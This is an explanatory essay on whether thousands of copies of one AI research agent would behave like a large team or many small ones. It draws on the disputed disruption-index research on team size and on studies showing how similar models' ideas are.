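# Whether Many Parallel AI Research Copies Would Behave Like One Large Team or Many Small Ones

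## Copies of an AI researcher and the finding about team size

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. AI companies want such agents above all for research on AI itself, and they could run thousands of copies of the same model at once. It is unclear whether those copies would act like one enormous team or several thousand tiny ones. Sociologists who study human science have linked small teams to work that opens new directions and large teams to work that extends existing ones. The difference would matter a good deal if that link is real and carries over to machines, but neither is settled.

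### What copies share

A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. A copy is one running instance of the model. All copies have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge, habits of reasoning and gaps.

The copies differ in their context, which is the text each one is working from: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results it has seen, and its own notes so far. An operator can also give copies different tasks and tools. Even two copies with identical contexts will usually diverge a little, because the software picks each next word partly at random. No human laboratory has researchers this similar, since even two scientists from the same graduate school have read different books and failed at different projects.

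Unlike with human staff, a company pays to train an AI researcher only once, and each further copy costs only the chips and electricity to run it. In an interview for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest advances in AI at perhaps "double digits". By contrast, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) roughly estimates that OpenAI's hardware could run seven million human-equivalent workers on the tasks AI can already do.

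Current agents are not yet automated researchers in the full sense. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had met its goal, announced the previous autumn, of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the company's estimate that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some researchers' agents already cost as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

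### The 2019 study

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) make the claim about team size in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, but the scores behind their main result cover only 24.2 million journal articles, 2.5 million US patents and 26,900 code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share and copy one another's code.

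Their measure, the disruption index, works from citations. Take a paper, and gather every later paper that cites either it or anything in its reference list. Some of these cite the paper alone ($n_i$), some cite it together with its references ($n_j$), and some cite only the references ($n_k$). The index is

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

If six later papers cite the work but not its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references, D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 marks disruptive work, which later researchers cite in place of what came before it. A score near −1 marks consolidating work (Wu and colleagues call it "developing"), which they cite along with its predecessors. Two famous physics papers with similar citation counts have very different scores. The 1987 paper that introduced self-organised criticality, a model of how avalanches and similar events arise,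 scores 0.86, in the top 1%. A 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of very cold matter, scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%. Consolidating work can still be important, as the 1995 paper helped win a Nobel Prize.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, the average disruption of their output fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Solo authors placed 8.6% of their papers among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% for teams of ten. But teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper.

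Wu and colleagues checked whether large teams simply attract a different sort of scientist by comparing the same people's work in teams of different sizes, and most of the effect remained. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that nearly two thirds of it remained. This result matters more for copies than the headline finding does, because keeping the researcher the same while changing the team is about as close as human data can come to the case of identical copies.

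The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but the only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Researchers in those fields publish mostly at conferences, which the database of papers left out. So the evidence is thinnest for the field in which automated researchers would mostly work. The GitHub data only partly fill this gap because they include so few scored repositories.

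### The dispute

Nobody disputes the raw pattern. *SciSciNet*, a public database for the study of science, shows it again across 48.6 million publications, and the study's sharpest critics also reproduced it. They disagree with Wu and colleagues about its cause, and the leading alternative explanation is the length of reference lists.

Larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely someone who cites the paper is to also cite something on the list. That citation then counts as "together" instead of "alone", which lowers D. A longer list also brings in more later papers that cite only the references, which increases the denominator and moves the score towards zero. A big team could therefore score lower than a small one even if its work broke with the past just as much.

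Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) pressed this point in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, using 7.8 million articles. After controlling for the numbers of references and citations, they found that team size had a tiny effect, which turned positive at eight or more coauthors. They also objected to using percentiles, because most papers have a D very close to zero, so a trivial change in the score can move a paper far up or down the ranking. That objection seems right, and it means a drop of 70 percentile points sounds larger than the underlying change in citations.

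Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, tracing the positive result to its citation window. Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from the first five years after publication, and small teams' papers tend to be cited late. Lin and his coauthors reproduced the positive slope with the critics' model, but when they lengthened the window, the slope turned negative at about ten years. They found the same pattern in 676,831 papers from 2005, using windows of five and twenty years. On this evidence, the negative link between team size and disruption holds after controlling for reference length, citation impact and period.

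In October 2026, however, Huang and Xie (2026) re-examined reference lists in a corpus of about 60 million papers in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They first shuffled the citation links at random, which destroys any real disruption, and found that about 85% of the fall in D from short reference lists to longer ones remained. They then randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their lists matched those of single-author papers in length, and recalculated D. Disruption now rose with team size for every citation window from two to thirty years, and with no time limit, so a short window cannot explain this reversal.

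Huang and Xie also proposed a replacement index, 1D, which scores a paper against one of its references at a time and averages the results. The 1D score rises with team size in all four broad domains of science they examined. It also separates breakthroughs from ordinary papers much better than the old index does. Across six sets of recognised breakthroughs, 1D ranked a breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% for the old index.

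Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They noted that 1D rates the Bose–Einstein paper as strongly disruptive, at +0.61, even though it extended another group's discovery of the same year. Among 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 have a negative D, and 106 of those turn positive under 1D. This happens because 1D counts all references equally, most references have few citations, and a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score. If its sign is ignored, D can do much of what 1D does in telling breakthroughs from ordinary papers, which suggests that 1D partly detects importance rather than direction. Lin, Yang and Wu also used 9.4 million articles to compare papers with equal numbers of references. Papers by several authors were still more likely than solo papers to fall in the most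 consolidating 5%, especially papers by ten or more authors.

The critics have shown that reference counts distort the old index so much that nobody should quote the 2019 slope as the size of a real effect. Their evidence for a reversal is weaker, because it depends either on deleting references, which itself changes the score (Huang and Xie call the exercise a diagnostic), or on an index that almost never classes a major paper as consolidating. The reply also proves less than its title implies. It shows that large teams write more of the strongly consolidating papers, but not that small teams write more of the disruptive ones once reference counts are equal, so large teams could still write more of both.

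All of this assumes that citation patterns capture disruption. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, regard that as unresolved and see no consensus on a better variant of the index. They plan to ask immunologists to name the revolutionary discoveries in their field and to compare the answers with the index's scores.

### What each answer would leave of the analogy

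If Wu and colleagues are right, a company that joins all its copies into one connected group risks getting a great deal of competent work that extends existing ideas and few new directions. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders of human science to back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", as a venture capitalist would. The same advice would apply to copies if whatever makes large human teams cautious also affects software.

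If Huang and Xie are right, the warning no longer applies. But they do not claim that size causes disruption, so their finding does not show that adding copies to a team would make it more disruptive. They suggest that size might stand for other things, including division of labour, access to special resources and the pooling of different people's knowledge. Copies can divide labour and share equipment, but they have less varied knowledge to pool than a human team because they all had the same training.

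If the effect disappears when measured properly, the research on human teams gives no reason to expect copies to behave more like one large team or many small ones. In any of these cases, the number of authors on a paper is a poor guide to how copies would behave, because it combines factors that an operator of AI agents can set separately.

### Three tests for copies

People on a large team usually pursue related ideas, hear about one another's results regularly, and answer to a leader who decides which experiments go ahead. People spread across many small teams usually have none of these connections to one another. Because the three connections tend to occur together among humans, the number of authors can serve as a proxy for all of them. Copies of an AI researcher can have some of these connections without the others, and each can be measured.

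The overlap of ideas is the easiest to check. Researchers can give the same open problem to many copies separately and count the distinct directions in their proposals. To measure influence, they can let some copies read the others' messages or results, keep the rest isolated, and compare what the two groups then propose. Control over testing depends on how the work is organised, specifically on how many people or agents can commit computing time to an experiment without anyone else's approval.

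A thousand isolated copies that each receive the same instructions and a small budget are, in terms of influence and control, a thousand teams of one. But if their identical weights lead most of them to the same few ideas, the company will have paid for a thousand experiments that explore only a few directions, duplication that a large human team would at least have noticed.

Each copy could instead have different literature and tools, so that the proposals vary, while a single panel chooses twenty of them to test. The ideas would then resemble those of many small teams, but the experiments would reflect one panel's taste. Something like this already happens at OpenAI, where researchers often run agents in several sessions at once while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

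How much the copies influence one another can also vary independently. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers might share whatever each one learns, and counts this as a reason to expect fast progress, but such sharing would spread a mistaken hunch to every copy just as quickly.

Evidence from human science hints that control over resources can matter more than team size. Wu and colleagues found that among papers acknowledging money from major government funders, small teams were as inclined to consolidate existing work as large ones. They could not say why, but their suggestions included conservative review and applicants writing the proposals they expect reviewers to like. A thousand separate copies that all had to apply to one panel for computing time would be in much the same position.

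## Which causes of the small-team effect would apply to copies

Besides cautious funding panels, researchers have given other reasons why large human teams might consolidate and small ones disrupt. Copies of a model share only some of the circumstances behind these reasons. The reasons could still matter even if Huang and Xie are right that larger teams write more disruptive papers on average. For example, deference to a single leader could narrow what a large team attempts, while its better equipment more than made up for the loss.

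### Communication and consensus

A team of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people, 1,225 for 50, and 499,500 for 1,000 copies. People cannot keep up so many conversations, so large teams appoint coordinators and agree on a plan that everyone can follow without constant discussion. Such a plan is easier to write when everyone already knows the parts of the problem. An unfamiliar idea takes longer to explain, and in a large team more people have to understand it before work can start.

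The evidence that communication overhead affects what teams produce is indirect. In the 2017 version of their study, Wu and colleagues measured how often papers combined work from journals in distant fields. Surprising combinations became more common as teams grew to eight or ten members, then became rarer, and the largest teams produced them less often than solo authors. Wu and colleagues favoured the explanation that two distant ideas are more likely to be combined in a published paper when a few people know both than when the knowledge is spread across many people. That fits an effect of communication overhead, but they did not measure communication, and very large teams may do a different kind of science.

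Copies avoid part of the communication burden of large human teams because they have the same vocabulary and background, and one can pass another its complete notes in an instant. But reading still takes time and money. If 1,000 copies each wrote a 500-word report every hour and read everyone else's, each would read about half a million words an hour, the length of several novels. In separate groups of ten, each would read 4,500. The operator decides which copies read each other's reports, and therefore how much of the burden remains.

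Talking also creates pressure to agree. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) lists three such pressures that earlier research attributes to large teams: pressure to take fewer risks, to resist outside perspectives and to tone down one's own views. Wu and colleagues also suggest that large teams avoid gambles because they need a steady run of successes to keep their funding, while small groups have little to lose. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of publication records, and neither they nor Kamal and Baten watched a team choose a project.

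A copy has no salary to protect, but it may still move towards the opinions it reads, so an operator who wants independent proposals should collect them before showing any copy what the others think. Letting each copy start experiments that need little compute without the others' consent also helps. Neither measure reduces the agreement that identical weights may produce before the copies communicate.

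### Leaders, careers and money

In many large teams, a few senior people choose the question and everyone else helps to answer it. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied this in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, using 89,575 statements describing what each author did on papers in four journals. They classed authors as leaders if they conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research, and as supporters if they did tasks such as collecting data or commenting on drafts. A team's "L-ratio" is the share of its members who are leaders. Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate this ratio for 16.4 million papers, and its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the true ratios where these were known.

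Flat teams, those with a high L-ratio, were more likely to write unusually novel papers and less likely to extend existing work. The difference held when the same person moved between flat and hierarchical teams of the same size. Hierarchical teams, in which fewer than half the members led, grew from 50% of all teams in 1950 to 70% in 2015.

The novelty result is the more reliable of the two because it is based on unusual combinations of topics. The other result uses the disruption index in reverse, so it has the same problem with reference lists. Xu and colleagues also say that the causality remains unclear. People may choose a flat team when a problem is still open-ended. According to *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of hierarchical teams in East Asia, earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation depending on how they defined leadership.

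Companies can easily build the same hierarchy out of copies. If one copy divides a project among 99 others, the L-ratio is 0.01, and if all 100 choose their own questions, it is 1. Human hierarchies often reflect real differences in experience, so flattening them can put novices in charge. A company can let every copy set a direction without this problem, because a subordinate copy has the same weights as the lead copy and could do the lead's job.

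A human leader is a different matter, because one person's attention does not grow with the number of copies. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory in which a leader with judgement C divides a fixed amount of attention among projects. If X is the total amount of execution (coding, experiments, data collection), the laboratory's output is

$$Y = C^{1-\beta}X^{\beta}$$

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on execution. At Fourie's benchmark of β = 0.6, ten times the execution gives only about four times the output, since each project now gets a tenth of the attention. The model is about the quantity of research, not its originality. But a person who has a few minutes for each project has good reason to approve the ones that need little supervision, and those will mostly be extensions of familiar work.

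Scientists' careers also depend on credit, which teamwork "divides and obscures", as the economist Benjamin Jones notes in *The Rise of Research Teams* (2021). Someone who will be seventh of twelve authors gains little by pushing the others to try a strange idea, and loses a good deal if it fails. Copies don't have this problem because they have no reputation or job to lose. The nearest equivalent for them is training, which could make a model prefer safe projects if its developer rewarded it mainly for completing tasks that graders approve of. But every copy would then have that preference, whether it worked alone or with a thousand others.

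The effects of funding would be harder for copies to escape, because AI experiments need computing time and somebody has to allocate it. Government-funded small teams consolidate as much as large ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers are cautious, applicants anticipate that caution, and teams must stick to the plans they promised. A copy that has to report progress against an approved proposal would be just as constrained. A company could avoid this by giving each copy a small budget to spend as it likes and requiring formal approval only for large experiments.

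### What researchers read, and who is new

Wu and colleagues also found that solo authors and small teams tend to cite older and less popular work, while large teams draw on recent successes. They point out that large teams are unlikely to do this out of ignorance, because a team with more members should know of at least as many obscure papers. The finding is based on the age and citation counts of the cited papers, so the dispute over the disruption index does little to weaken it.

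A copy could read a neglected paper from 1974 as easily as last week's most discussed result, provided that someone has digitised it, but it might not look for the older paper. Famous results take up more of a model's training text and probably come up first unless the instructions point elsewhere. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites an analysis of 41.3 million natural science papers in which researchers using AI worked in teams with 1.33 fewer people, yet covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) treats such narrowing as a side effect of choices that make sense for each researcher. Copies have no careers to consider, so these figures cannot settle what copies would do, but they do suggest that a smaller team will not seek out neglected work just because it is small.

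Beginners seem to offset the effect of team size. Kamal and Baten examined more than 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 and counted how many authors on each had never published before. Teams with a larger share of these beginners scored as more disruptive at every team size, in every decade and in all 19 disciplines. The gain was largest in big teams, so big teams full of beginners were almost as disruptive as small teams full of beginners. Beginners cited less popular work, as Wu and colleagues' small teams did, but that work was no older than what others cited.

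The correlation between the share of beginners and a paper's disruption rank is weak, at 0.11, and accounts for about 1% of the variation. It also uses the old disruption index, so some of the pattern may be an artefact if beginners write shorter reference lists. However, Kamal and Baten found the same tendency when they separately measured how unusual the combinations of journals in a reference list were. They make no claim about cause.

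If newcomers do help, it could be because they have no stake in the field's existing theories or because they have not yet absorbed its assumptions. A fresh copy shares only the first trait. It has never defended a theory in print, but it has already learned the textbook view of what works in training, and instructions to ignore that view will not remove it from the weights. No group of copies, large or small, therefore includes newcomers who lack the field's assumptions, so a company cannot add such newcomers to make a large group more open to new ideas, as a university department can.

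### The burden of knowledge

One of the main reasons people form research teams is that nobody can know enough alone. As science accumulates, each person can master a shrinking share of it, so researchers specialise more narrowly and need colleagues to cover the rest. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) quoted Einstein's 1932 remark that investigators were inevitably "confined to a smaller and smaller section" of knowledge.

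Jones also described measurements showing that the further a scientist's new paper is from their earlier work, the less likely it is to have a large impact. This "pivot penalty" was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper again in the 2010s. An economist who wants to use methods from biochemistry does better to work with a biochemist.

A language model is trained on both literatures. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that this breadth may let AI overcome the limits on individual human creativity. The breadth would matter especially if Wu and colleagues are right that distant ideas combine best within a few people's experience, because a single copy could make connections that a team of fifty specialists would miss. A company also would not need fifty copies to cover fifty fields.

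A research project might still need fifty copies to do the work, however much each one knows. Jones compares research to a corridor of closed doors and warns that choosing which door to open is often only the beginning. Someone then has to run the experiments and build whatever they make possible, which can take many workers.

Recent changes in human teams show that the two reasons can occur separately. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, analysed over 300 million works and found that the long decline in single-author papers halted or partly reversed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The trend turned upwards relative to its earlier course in 23 of 26 fields. The change was largest in fields where coauthors mainly supply writing, code and statistics, and almost absent in chemistry and physics, which rely on laboratories and instruments. *This Time Is Different* (2026), based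 on 4.8 million papers, found that teams using generative AI are smaller than teams using earlier kinds of AI.

By contrast, *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites work in which AI-related resources moved towards larger teams. Fourie tracked 2,279 lead researchers through 2025 and found no detectable difference in team-size changes between those whose work is mostly physical and those whose work AI can more easily take over. Coding agents spread among researchers only at the end of that year, so it is early to expect a difference.

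Matsui's most useful result for the question of copies is that the new solo authors' papers covered a range 23% narrower than those of researchers who kept writing with others, and lay no further from the solo authors' own earlier work. AI had replaced some of the labour of coauthors without moving the solo authors into new areas. Each of them still had one person's interests, and a copy without a speciality might explore more widely, but Matsui's data give no sign that working without coauthors is enough by itself to broaden research.

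Breadth could even be a disadvantage. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model AI as a tool that condenses existing knowledge before people recombine it. Condensing lightens the burden of knowledge but may discard something that later turns out to be valuable, and under some conditions faster AI progress then slows innovation. A thousand copies working from the same weights would be more likely to discard the same things than a thousand human specialists, who would each discard different ones.

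### Large teams may get different problems

Some of the link between team size and consolidation may come from how teams form. A particle accelerator needs hundreds of people, and nobody builds one until there is a specific theoretical prediction to test. When Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's work across teams of different sizes, about a third of the size effect disappeared. They suggest that differences between kinds of science account for that third.

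That comparison also accounted for the wording of titles and abstracts, but wording shows a paper's subject better than it shows how mature the problem is. The same physicist might test an odd idea with one student and then join forty colleagues to measure an effect that theory already predicts, and the two abstracts could look much alike. Wu and colleagues also found that successful small-team research often becomes the basis for later large-team successes, as would be expected if problems attract more people as they mature. So selection could well explain more than a third. Selection is equally a problem for the opposite finding, and Huang and Xie accept that topic choice and selection into collaboration may explain their own result.

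The tendency to assign large teams to mature problems would carry over to copies almost unchanged. A hundred copies can test a hundred settings of a known training method at once, but a vague question leaves most of them idle until one of them makes it testable. Companies will therefore tend to put their largest groups on mature problems, and those groups will tend to produce consolidating work. An observer could easily mistake the effect of these assignments for a lack of imagination in large groups. Companies could check this cheaply by giving the same open problem to randomly chosen groups of different sizes and comparing the results, which funders of human science can seldom afford to do.

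### Cloning one excellent researcher

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected to the assumption that the supply of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power. The commenter argued that an extra copy, unlike a human recruit, brings no new ideas, training or background.

The answer was a thought experiment in which a leading laboratory can either duplicate its talented researcher Ava n times or hire n more engineers. The duplicates start with only Ava's training, but they could retrain and think of new ideas, as engineers do all the time. Hiring draws on a limited pool of talent. Because the best candidates go first, each later recruit is on average a little worse than the one before, while the thousandth Ava is as good as the first. The duplicates also work on different tasks in parallel, so they are not comparable to one person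 thinking about a single task for longer.

The argument about hiring is strong. If Tom Davidson is right that only a double-digit number of people are behind AI's biggest advances, the quality of recruits must drop quickly once a company has hired them. A thousand copies of Ava would then do many jobs better than the next thousand engineers the company could hire.

The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected the gains to shrink as the number of copies grew. The commenter said a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", where nobody would challenge her blind spots and biases, and that scientific advances usually come from collaboration and fierce disagreement.

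Suppose each researcher has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain flaw in an experiment. If ten researchers check it and their oversights are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if Ava misses it because of something she never learned, her copies will all miss it too, however many there are. The same goes for a promising idea that she would dismiss on sight. Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, since chance and context make them differ a little.

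The retraining is the weakest step in Ava's defence. A human duplicate who spent three years on computer vision would develop different instincts from one who spent them on chip design. Copies of a model differ only in their contexts and notes unless the company changes their weights, and notes are a poor substitute for three years of experience. This lack of varied experience hardly matters for work that anyone can check, such as making a program run faster, and there copies of an excellent researcher are probably worth more than the same number of average recruits. For deciding which research directions to try, the recruits' unusual backgrounds may make them more valuable than their lower average ability suggests.

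The table sets out what happens to each cause when copies replace people.

| Cause among people | For copies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Communication costs grow with the number of pairs | Depends on design | Copies need less explanation, but reading still costs time and money, and the operator chooses who reads whom |
| Pressure towards consensus and safe projects | Depends on design | Isolated copies cannot influence one another, though identical weights may make them agree anyway |
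| Direction by a senior leader | Depends on design | Any copy can lead, but a single coordinating copy or a busy human can still set every direction |
| Careers and credit | Removed | Copies have no reputation, promotion or job at stake |
| Funding | Depends on design | One panel that approves all computing time would recreate the pressure, and small free budgets would relieve it |
| Newcomers offset the effect of size | Removed | Every copy has already absorbed the field's assumptions, so large groups lose this remedy |
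| Small teams use older and less popular work | Depends on design | Copies can read anything, but may favour famous results unless the operator assigns other reading |
| Large teams form around mature problems | Carried over | Mature problems are still the easiest to divide among many workers |
| Burden of knowledge, which makes large teams necessary | Removed in large part | Each copy already knows many fields, although big projects still need many hands |

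## How similar the ideas and judgements of copies are

Because copies of a model have identical weights, they may agree even before reading each other's output. Several large studies published since 2025 provide evidence of how strong this tendency is. None tested a thousand copies of one model working on a single research problem, so most of the evidence comes from comparing large collections of ideas from models with ideas from people.

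### Why copies agree without talking

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each copy draws its answer at random according to those probabilities. Answers from copies with the same weights and context are therefore more like repeated rolls of one loaded die than the opinions of separate people. If the model gives a proposal an 80% chance, about 80 of 100 isolated copies will make it.

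Training on human text makes a model more likely to suggest approaches that are common in the literature than rare ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) used a chain of six agents in four attempts to write machine-learning papers. They list a bias towards defaults from the training data as one of the recurring failures.

A clearer case is the null hypothesis, a prediction that an expected effect is absent. Scientists tend not to publish null results, so few appear in models' training data. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models the puzzles behind recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and asked for hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the preprints had proposed a null in only 0.8% of them, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null, no model did. Running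 more copies of any of these models would produce the missing null hypotheses slowly at best.

After this initial training, developers post-train the model on answers that human raters or automatic tests approve of. Post-training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely, so it can narrow what a model proposes even when the answers it makes rarer were reasonable. How much it contributes is unclear. Bao and colleagues found that models without post-training did not consistently propose more nulls, so the training text seems the likelier cause of that gap, at least.

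Copies' ideas and judgements become even more similar when operators give every copy the same instructions and papers to read, because the only remaining source of difference is the random choice of words.

### What concentration costs

A simple formula shows how much a loaded die matters. Suppose n copies each choose one research direction independently, and each copy has probability $p_i$ of choosing direction i. One copy misses that direction with probability $1 - p_i$, and all n copies miss it with probability $(1 - p_i)^n$. The expected number of directions that at least one copy chooses is therefore

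$$D(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

If 100 copies each independently choose one of 100 equally likely research directions, each direction has a 63% chance of being chosen by at least one copy, so the copies cover about 63 directions on average. If each copy instead has a 45% chance of choosing each of two favourites, and the other 98 directions equally share the remaining 10%, the copies cover only about 11.5 directions on average. They almost certainly cover both favourites, but each of the other directions has less than a 10% chance of being chosen.

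Adding copies increases the number of directions covered, but inefficiently. With the same two favourites, a thousand copies would cover about 65 directions, roughly as many as a hundred evenly spread copies would cover. About 900 of the thousand would be working on the two favourites.

Some directions are more valuable than others, but the formula counts them all equally. If the two favourites are also the two best, the company loses much less than the count suggests. Some repetition is also useful, because one copy may succeed where another makes a mistake. The loss is serious when the best direction is among the 98. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the probabilities for a real research problem, or even exactly where one direction ends and the next begins.

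### Similar answers to ordinary requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how repetitive models' everyday answers are. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, for things like slogans and metaphors, 50 times each. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. This score is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

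In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same self-help motto, word for word. Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause because companies keep training details secret, but they suggest that the models may have shared data sources or been trained on text written by other models.

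There is real repetition, but the raw scores exaggerate it. Jiang and colleagues gave the scores of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference for the scale, but any two sensible replies to the same request will be more similar than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study.

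Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, without using embeddings. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, meaning the answers were about as varied as an even split between slightly fewer than two metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, across which the effective number of ideas averaged 3.34.

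By the same measure, the invented example with two favourites has an effective number of about 4, which is within the range that models produce, at least for metaphors.

People's answers might be no more varied, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

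### Research ideas compared with published papers

Models might vary more when asked for research proposals, because a proposal builds on existing literature. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each agent received five related papers and had to propose a question and a method. They combined five models with five ways of organising the work, from a single request to a tournament between competing hypotheses. All the prompts asked for novelty, and every arrangement except the single request let the agent search for more papers.

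Within a research area, the average distance between two model ideas (one minus their cosine similarity) was 0.554, or 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two human papers. This gap appeared in 11 of the 12 fields, the exception being mathematics. It persisted even though the model ideas came from many different sets of starting papers. Ideas from different models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570. Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the most similar ideas, with an average distance of 0.518.

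The ideas also stayed close to their five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a human paper may cite one of the five for a minor detail while studying something else. The content of the ideas is better evidence. Only 10.5% of them included a research question that the starting papers lacked, while 90.4% included a new method. New methods for existing questions are closer to consolidating work than to disruptive work, even though these agents were not part of a large team. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 900 agents in 35 laboratories, whose research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

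Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted ideas by type instead of measuring distances between them. They extracted the central idea from each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier studies that it seemed to build on. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and asked them to propose ideas. Another model classified the motivation and the method of every idea, using seven categories for each. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human checkers.

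Connecting separate literatures, methods or findings was the motivation for 12.1% of human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of model ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. People more often proposed replacing one faulty component or separating two mechanisms that others had treated as one.

Chen and colleagues summarised how evenly the ideas were spread with normalised entropy. If k is the number of categories and $p_c$ the share of ideas in category c, this is

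$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The evenness score equals 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when one category contains everything. For motivations, human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Given the same earlier studies, two models from different companies also produced ideas that were more similar to each other (cosine similarity of 0.83) than to the human paper (0.72 and 0.78).

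The prompt may explain some of this, since instructing the models to find gaps across the papers in front of them is likely to encourage proposals that connect those papers. Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other wordings, so the prompt is probably not the whole explanation. The broad categories are a bigger limitation for the question of copies. Two proposals that both connect separate literatures may connect completely different ones, so copies could favour one type of idea and still cover many topics.

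### Whether reasoning widens the range

Bao and colleagues studied 19 ordinary chat models and seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For any given paper, the chat models' hypotheses clustered tightly. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more varied, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they turned on reasoning in two models. The share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

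Both results could be right if reasoning makes a model vary the subject of its ideas more but rely more on one kind of argument. Chen and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, because they changed only the reasoning, but they tested just two models. Bao and colleagues tested many more, but their reasoning models may differ from the chat models in other ways.

Bao and colleagues also pooled the output of seven reasoning models. Together the models matched the variety of human authors, but a hundred copies of one of them might not. The study did not cover AI research either. It left out arXiv, where most computing and mathematics preprints appear, partly because models might have memorised its papers. So the most encouraging result about the variety of model ideas has not been tested on copies of one model doing AI research.

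### From similar text to narrow research

Average distance is a poor guide to the number of directions, so Tang and Yang's gap of 7.5% could accompany a much larger difference in the number of directions. Suppose two ideas are at distance 0 if they follow the same direction and 1 otherwise. Two random copies differ 99% of the time if there are 100 equally likely directions, and 90% of the time if there are ten. The average distance falls by only 9%, while the number of directions that 100 copies cover falls from about 63 to ten.

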